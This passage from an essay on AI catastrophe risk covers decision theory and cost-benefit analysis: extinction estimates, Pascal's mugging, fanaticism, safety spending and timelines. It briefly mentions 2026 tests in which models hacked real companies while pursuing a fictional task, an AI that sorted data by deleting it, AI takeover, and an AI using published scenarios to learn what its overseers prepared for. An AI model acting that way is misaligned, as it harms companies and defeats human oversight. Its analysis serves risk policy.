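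The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and each of them rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although these were for a catastrophe defined as about 800 million deaths. Estimates also differ when the definition is the same. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts typically put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

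### The dispute over whether such numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. Astronomers have no reference class for asteroid impacts that destroy civilisations, but they can model the risk precisely by counting asteroids and calculating their orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has neither a reference class nor a precise model, so an expert's estimate of 10% is a feeling expressed as a number.

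It is also hard to tell who makes these estimates well. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. We can't check forecasts of extinction this way, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees. His *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) breaks the catastrophe into parts that have precedents: someone builds an AI more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and it displaces us. AI systems already beat people at many separate tasks. Some have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable or less well-defended species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability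 of each part, given that the earlier parts have happened, and multiply the results. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, the philosopher Toby Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe, and got 10%.

This method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't make the estimate precise. If each of Tokson's three parts has a probability between 20% and 60%, their product is between 0.8% and 21.6%. The precedents are also stronger evidence for some parts than for others. The hacking tests of 2026, in which models broke into real companies while pursuing a fictional task, are stronger evidence of misaligned behaviour than anything Tokson could cite in 2024. The history of extinct species is weaker evidence, because none of those species designed its competitor or could test it in advance.

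Tokson adds that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but that depends on how the survey question is worded. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), reports that the median answer among more than 2,500 researchers was 5% for some wordings and 10% for others. If a change of wording can double the answer, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust the precision of such estimates.

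But an official can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability. Someone who accepts the losses in the invented table and chooses open access over staged rules is acting as if takeover had less than about an 11% chance. Tokson prefers to choose by the worst case, which would avoid using probabilities. For those who use them, the dispute over the probability matters most when the switch point falls within the range of reasonable estimates. If a policy is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 5% or 10%.

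### Scenario writers and insurance underwriters

Someone has to think of an event before anyone can estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". People who study only past disasters will underestimate the danger from a new technology.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should write detailed stories about AI disasters while another estimates how likely and how costly they are. The process has six steps:

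1. An agency writes an account of one AI catastrophe, including who did what, where and in what order.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess and price risks, estimate the probability of the event and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real disasters and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into a new figure for the overall risk.
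5. The agency publishes the story and the figures.
6. The agency writes another story, and the process repeats.

In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and contaminates twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system closes. This account is more useful to an underwriter than the phrase "AI-assisted terrorism". It also shows where someone could have prevented the attack, for instance by monitoring what people ask the model or who uses certain laboratories.

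The expected annual loss is the number of catastrophes per year multiplied by their average cost. If catastrophes would happen once every 50 years on average and cost $500 billion each, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. An analyst who thought of only 30% of those catastrophes would estimate $3 billion.

This calculation helps only if the underwriters' estimates are about right on average, which Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would say that underwriters have no better basis for these probabilities than anyone else. In the main precedent, the US government already asks insurers to assess invented terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. This doesn't settle the matter, because the government asks mainly for the insurers' likely losses, not for the attack's probability.

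Separating the two teams is still a good idea. A writer who has spent weeks on a vivid disaster may start to believe in it, whereas an underwriter who had no part in inventing it can say it is nearly impossible. The process could therefore correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency. Publishing every story could help attackers, and an AI system could use the stories to find out what its overseers were prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some of the work may have to stay secret.

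### How much to spend on safety

Another way to handle an uncertain probability is to work out how high it must be for prevention to be worth the cost. Bostrom's case for Maxipok depended on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can count only the benefits to people alive today.

It does this with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use figures of about this size. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

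In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which they face at the end of a ten-year period. The risk that remains after they spend an amount *x* is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half the removable risk.

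When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly W − 1/(ξT). W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of that risk that one year's GDP would remove, and T is the length of the period in years. Ten years from now, the rest of an average American's life will be worth about 120 years of consumption at today's values. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, W is 120 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.6. If ξ is also 0.5 and T is 10, 1/(ξT) is 0.2, so the best share is roughly 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP.

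The approximation breaks down at such a high level, because people would be giving up things they badly need and each extra dollar would remove less risk than the one before. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
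| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when ξ × T × W is less than about 1. In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending becomes worthwhile when the extinction risk over the decade exceeds roughly 0.3%.

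That is far below the 5% or 10% that AI researchers typically give, though their estimates cover a longer period. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is only about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, so on their view the best amount to spend is zero. The result depends just as much on how effective the spending is, and there is almost no evidence about that. If spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount would be zero even with a 1% risk.

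Jones makes a good case for safety spending that has no serious side effects. But in his model people can only reduce the risk of extinction or consume more, and neither choice makes a dictatorship or any other danger more likely. An official therefore can't use the model to choose between central control and open access.

### A package of measures for the United States

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply similar reasoning to a list of actual measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next century, they use Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. This is equivalent to 1.85% per decade, which gives each American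 roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. This makes the package worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. On assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

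The crucial assumption is that the package reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley support by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, if the reduction is less than about 0.08 points, the package fails a cost-benefit test that counts only benefits to people now alive.

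The AI measures account for at most $10 billion of the cost. Judged separately on the same cautious figures, they would be worthwhile even if they reduced the risk by only about 1 in 65,000. By contrast, a restriction on AI that cost 1% of US GDP every year for a decade, or about $2.8 trillion in total, would need to reduce the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Measures can also make one another less useful. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. An official who evaluates several policies separately and adds up the benefits will therefore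 overestimate what they achieve together.

### The benefits that people lose by waiting

Neither calculation includes the benefits advanced AI might bring to people who would otherwise die before it arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares those benefits with the risk, considering only people now alive. He likens their position to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

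In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, its medical advances keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of disaster increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

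This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result comes almost entirely from the assumption that successful AI would extend the average remaining life to 1,400 years. If it extended it from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year, with the original life expectancies, lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%.

The model also values a gamble at its average outcome. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, so it counts as better than a certain 40, though very few people would accept that bet. We can use the 97% limit to work out when average lifespan rises, but not to decide what risk people should take.

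Bostrom's more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and falls by 15% of its current level each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 83%, a relative gain of almost 4%. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, about 2.5% of them die during that year, so waiting is worthwhile. By the third year, the relative gain is only about 2.5%, roughly the same as the share of people who die, so there is no longer a reason to wait.

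Assuming a constant death rate simplifies the calculation, but it affects the result. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year. This rate is lower than 2.5% because most people are still far from old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best delay in this example would be about nine years.

Under most of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom finds that the best delay is no more than a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, the danger soon passes, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

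In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious about what he has shown, and says in a preface to the online version that anyone who wants to know the best timing overall must also consider other important factors. One is the interests of future people, which led him to accept extremely long delays when he argued for Maxipok.

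Jones found a similar tension in earlier work on how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his model, they should accept quite large risks if AI also helps them live much longer. Houlden (2024), in a post about *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model and shows that the case for taking such risks is weaker if the economy would also grow without advanced AI.

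So even if only people now alive count, preventing a catastrophe can be the main consideration when a safety measure is cheap and has few other effects. It is less likely to decide the matter when a policy would delay AI by years, because the delay may also lead to a very large number of deaths. The invented table leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. Under ordinary progress, it puts losses only 50 points higher with central control than with open access. If central control also delayed important medical treatments, that difference would grow. Ordinary progress has a probability of 80%, so every extra 10 points of loss would add 8 points to central control's expected loss and strengthen the case for open access.

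## When the probability is tiny: fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The calculations so far have mostly used risks of about a percent or more, and policies that reduce them by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point. But expected value calculations have no minimum probability, so if the stakes are high enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Many people think a method that gives this result must be flawed, and some critics of AI regulation accuse its supporters of reasoning this way.

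### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the chance that the threat is real is far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3, so someone who maximises expected value should apparently pay.

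*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The real Pascal argued in the 17th century that a chance of eternal bliss was reason enough to believe in God. The mugger promises only a finite reward, so doubts about infinite rewards don't answer his argument.

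One natural defence is to believe the mugger less as the promise grows. Yudkowsky worried that the probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger promise. A standard way of assigning probabilities gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to describe, but a number as huge as 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write. He considered a further penalty for hypotheses that need vast computation, but thought it might also commit him to believing that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

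Another defence is that the mugger might just as easily kill people because you paid. That works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, since even a tiny difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine whether you should pay. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

### What fanaticism claims

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that an ε chance of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Expected value implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because *V* only has to be larger than *v*/ε. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ lives would be better than saving a million for certain.

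Most people find fanaticism about tiny probabilities absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and few would defend that choice on reflection.

The philosopher Bradley Monton has a better objection. Maximising expected value gives good results on average over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough to take a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson answers that countless people's decisions affect how well the world goes, so the results could still average out well over everyone's gambles combined. This answer helps if the gambles are independent, but it is less convincing for human extinction, where everyone's efforts succeed or fail together.

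### Fifty thousand small trades

The best argument for fanaticism doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten for a barely noticeable increase in risk. After 50,000 trades, your ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die without gaining any time.

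If every trade was an improvement, the last ticket should be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value risky prospects must therefore have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory accepts the whole chain, and prefers a tiny chance of something vast to any sure thing. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects at least one trade, and so allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
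- An intransitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who preferred each new ticket to the one before it, but preferred the first ticket to the final one, could pay for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a reckless gambler values the game above every prize it can pay. Whatever the gambler won, they would want to give it back and play again. A reckless person would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one, unless the infinite reward was proved impossible.

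### An upper limit on value

In a timid theory, an upper limit on value can explain why some trades aren't worth making. If no future could be worth more than a billion happy days to Pascal, the mugger's promise is worth at most a ten-millionth of a happy day, so Pascal should keep his wallet.

Setting an upper limit on value leads to extreme caution near that limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which heads gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. In a second version, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ years and tails adds one second to the misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the limit, you should choose the first version to avoid the extra second of misery. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a moral example in which it would be better to save some very large number of lives for certain than to have an almost certain chance of saving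 any larger number.

An upper limit on value doesn't stop tiny probabilities from driving decisions either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, total value is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true could therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive only if it is false.

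Any ceiling on value makes what is best today depend on ancient history, but Wilkinson argues that this dependence isn't unique to ceilings. The argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let facts about ancient Egypt affect what is best today, or sometimes refuse to rank two options despite knowing that they would prefer one of them whatever further research found. Other philosophers dispute this argument, and Wilkinson defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

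### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the 18th century. More recently, the philosopher Nicholas Smith has argued that it is permissible, and Monton has argued that people should do it.

It is hard to say how small a probability must be before we can ignore it. Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because sensible people ignored the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which was about that size. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 tails in a row. In Bostrom's story, the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise falls just below Monton's threshold, but if Pascal had been ten times less sceptical,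 Monton's rule wouldn't have protected him.

Smith argues that it is reasonable to ignore probabilities below some threshold because nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would then need its own margin of error, as would each new threshold, until people could ignore everything.

Any threshold also makes the answer depend on how finely people describe what might happen. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives the example of a pandemic that wipes out humanity between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. The chance of that is tiny, as it is for every other hour, but it would be mad to ignore the danger of pandemics for that reason.

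Tail discounting avoids this problem. It ranks all the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. If the slice is one in a million, a person ignores the worst and best millionths of the probability. Kosonen argues that extinction would usually still count, because there is a good chance of something better and some chance of something even worse.

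But every version of discounting has trouble when people choose in stages. Suppose an official ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and has chosen a programme with a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a million lives over one that would save one life for certain. Now suppose either programme will be funded only if a draw with a 1 in 10 chance succeeds. The chance of saving a million lives is now 1 in 50,000, which the official ignores, so the official pays a small fee to switch to the programme that saves one life. If the draw succeeds, the chance is 1 in 5,000 again and the official pays to switch back. Whatever happens in the draw, the official has paid for nothing. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that such "money pumps" can exploit people who discount small probabilities.

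Kosonen's asteroid example raises a more serious problem for public policy. Several defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid on course to hit Earth, but if all of them fire, they will probably succeed. If each operator ignores probabilities below some tiny threshold, nobody fires. To avoid this, operators must consider their combined chance of success, which is above the threshold.

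### Stochastic dominance

One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one level. Almost everyone agrees that people should prefer a prospect that dominates. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a million lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, because it is much less likely to save anyone.

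Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that this changes once people consider how unsure they are about everything else of value in the universe. For any target total value, saving one life for certain makes the difference between missing and reaching the target only if the rest of the universe falls short by less than one life. The gamble makes that difference if the rest falls short by less than a million lives and the gamble pays off, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If all those shortfalls are about equally likely, the gamble is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 times as likely to make the difference. If that is true for every target, the gamble dominates.

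As the probability gets smaller, the prize has to get larger, and eventually people's uncertainty about the universe isn't wide enough for the argument to work. Dominance then doesn't rank the options, so people are permitted to refuse the mugger. Tarsney's approach still favors many ordinary long shots but avoids the worst cases. Its drawback is that the choice between two charities depends on how uncertain people are about distant galaxies. Someone who cares only about the difference they make, not the total, has no reason to accept the argument's first step.

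Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, suggests that people can stop using decision theory when it leads to paradox. But an official would still need a way to tell when the theory had stopped working, and another way to choose.

### The dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) proved a "dismal theorem" that, under certain assumptions, people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future.

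The theorem assumes that an extra dollar becomes enormously valuable as people approach destitution, and that the probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. In the invented example below, each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level, the value of an extra dollar rises a hundredfold while the probability falls only tenfold.

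| Fall in consumption | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the one above, so the total grows without limit. If each further fall were a thousand times less likely than the last, the final column would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total of about 1.1.

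Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid, because people have only limited data for estimating how extreme the climate could become. He could make the expected loss finite by capping the loss, but the answer then depended heavily on the cap. He recognised that other dangers might have the same property, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems. If several dangers each have an unlimited expected loss, a government can't use the theorem to decide which to tackle first, or whether to accept a policy that reduces one and increases another.

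William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of ruin, but people don't behave that way about asteroids or any other risk. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require governments to keep failing to respond as the evidence got worse.

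That last point applies to some AI dangers more than others. Governments could see mass unemployment coming and change course, but they might not get that chance in a sudden takeover. His objection to unlimited willingness to pay applies to both.

### Whether the stakes are as large as they look

People who argue for tiny reductions in extinction risk usually assume that humanity has a very long future to lose. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that those who think the risk is high should often expect a short future.

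In a simple version of the model, humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. Surviving the present century is then worth *v*/*r* on average, counting this century and all later ones. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its expected benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, because extinction would remain just as likely in every later century.

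The benefit is much greater if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls and stays low. Suppose a policy reduces this century's risk by one percentage point. If the risk in every later century is 20%, the policy adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries, or five years, to the expected future. If the later risk is only 0.01%, the policy adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 centuries.

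Believers in a time of perils might say that advanced AI or settlements in space will eventually protect humanity. Thorstad doubts this, but doubt may not remove the problem. Someone who gives the safer future a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk every century, should value the policy at about 1.05 centuries, with almost all of that value coming from the 1% chance.

### Three probabilities to keep apart

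People who argue about whether AI policy is a Pascal's mugging often have different probabilities in mind. An official should ask how likely the catastrophe is, how likely this policy is to change the outcome, and how likely that change is to be for the better.

Suppose a policy reduces the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. The probability of the catastrophe limits what the policy can achieve. To reduce the risk by that much, the policy has to eliminate a hundredth of the risk if it starts at 1%, and a tenth if it starts at 0.1%.

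Now suppose the policy still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether humanity survives, but could cause extinction instead of preventing it. If it is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm, the expected number of lives saved is 800,000 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 16,000. Other probabilities give these results:

| Probability that the change is for the better | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
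| 100% | 800,000 |
| 75% | 400,000 |
| 51% | 16,000 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 49% | −16,000 |

At $10 million per life, the benefit falls from $8 trillion when the policy is certain to help to $160 billion when it is 51% likely to help. A policy costing $1 trillion would pass a cost-benefit test only in the first case. People often disagree about whether an AI policy would raise or lower the risk, for example whether slowing development makes a takeover less likely. An official may therefore learn more by studying how the policy works than by refining the estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

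### Whether AI policy is a Pascal's mugging

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market American think tank, tells policymakers in *Rules for Robots* to "avoid Pascal's mugging" and says the likelihood of a "Terminator scenario" is unclear. He accepts that governments should prioritise existential risks if someone shows that the danger is large enough. But he complains that many proposals to regulate AI lack evidence both that there is a real problem and that the remedy would work.

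The usual reply is that the estimated probabilities of catastrophe aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260. That estimate may be wrong, but it is far above Buffon's threshold, let alone Monton's, and people buy insurance and wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks.

This reply deals with only the first probability. Broughel's complaint about remedies concerns the other two, and a large risk doesn't show that a particular law would reduce it. The policy in the example, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, would be at Buffon's threshold and well above Condorcet's and Monton's. A single voter or donor has a much smaller chance, but Kosonen's asteroid example is a reason to judge their contributions as part of a joint effort.

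*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) combines all the difficulties in one case. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of a particular ale. He says the brewery also develops vaccines, needs another £2 for its electricity bill, and could save humanity from a disease that a secret organisation is preparing. Even if engineered pandemics are a serious danger, this pint will almost certainly not prevent one, and there is little reason to think that buying it is more likely to help than to harm. A proposal to make AI companies report dangerous incidents is different, because an official can examine how reporting would help, how it has worked in aviation, and what could go wrong.

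Some arguments for AI policy resemble the mugging. Kosonen cites a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that assumes 100 trillion people will live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a million lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. An official can test an argument by leaving out future generations. If the policy is still worthwhile, the argument for it doesn't depend on a tiny chance of affecting an enormous future. If the policy is no longer worthwhile, the official has to decide whether to accept fanaticism or one of its alternatives.

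An official who accepts fanaticism can still be swayed by tiny probabilities when unsure whether a policy would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a policy with a 51% chance of lowering the risk and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount would be worth 20,000 lives for every millionth of a percentage point of that change. A larger future would make up for any smaller advantage. Beckstead and Thomas add that someone who is unsure whether recklessness is correct, and responds by maximising expected utility across theories, will also act recklessly.

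### Why speculative policies look better than they are

Officials usually compare a long shot with many other policies, and the policy with the highest estimated benefit is likely to be one whose benefit was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens even if the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high.

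The effect is strongest for the least certain estimates. Suppose ten speculative policies would each save 100 lives, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1,000. The highest estimate will average about 1,640 lives. With a standard deviation of 10, it would average about 115.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar policies usually achieve, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. Suppose the true benefits of such policies average 100 lives, with a standard deviation of 100. If both the true benefits and the errors follow a normal distribution, the share of the gap between the estimate and the average that the official should keep is:

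100² ÷ (100² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the error. For a speculative policy with an estimate of 1,640 and an *s* of 1,000, the share is about 1%, so the corrected estimate is about 115. For a well-studied policy with an estimate of 200 and an *s* of 50, the share is 80%, so the corrected estimate is 180. The well-studied policy is the better choice, although its original estimate was an eighth as large.

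This correction depends on what the official believes about policies in general. If a few policies are thousands of times better than average, a normal distribution is the wrong assumption, and the formula will lead the official to reject some of the best ones. Supporters of work on existential risk often believe that such policies exist. They would need evidence for this other than the high estimates themselves, such as earlier estimates of the same kind that turned out to be about right.

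## Whether to concentrate on the scenario where action has most effect

Some people who work on AI use the argument from leverage to justify concentrating on a scenario that they think is neither the most likely nor the worst. They expect their work to make the biggest difference there.

### Probability times leverage

The argument for concentrating on the scenario where action has most effect is usually about timelines, which are forecasts of how soon AI will transform the world. Short timelines put this within a few years, and long ones put it a decade or more away. A scenario's weight is its probability times its leverage, which is how much difference the work would make if that scenario happened.

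Suppose short timelines have a probability of 20% and long timelines have a probability of 80%. A researcher can start a project that helps only on short timelines or one that helps only on long timelines. The short-timelines project is better only if its leverage is more than four times greater, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the leverage has to be (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times greater:

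| Probability of short timelines | Leverage needed, relative to long timelines |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 0.7 |

Well-informed people disagree across most of this range. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a little under a 30% chance, up from about 15% previously, that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance above 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). To be the better choice, short-timelines work needs almost six times the leverage of long-timelines work if the chance is 15%, but could have less leverage if it is 60%.

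These forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Anyone whose plans depend on being just above or below a switch point will probably have to reconsider them.

### Why short timelines might offer more leverage

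Each person's contribution will probably matter more if AI transforms the world soon, mainly because fewer people will have worked on its dangers by then. If it happens in 2028, only people who are already working on those dangers, or who start very soon, can help. If it takes until 2045, governments and universities will have had almost two decades to join in.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so the chance of solving it rises by about the same amount each time the total work doubles. An extra year of work then raises the chance of solving a problem by a tenth as much if that problem will receive ten times as much work in total.

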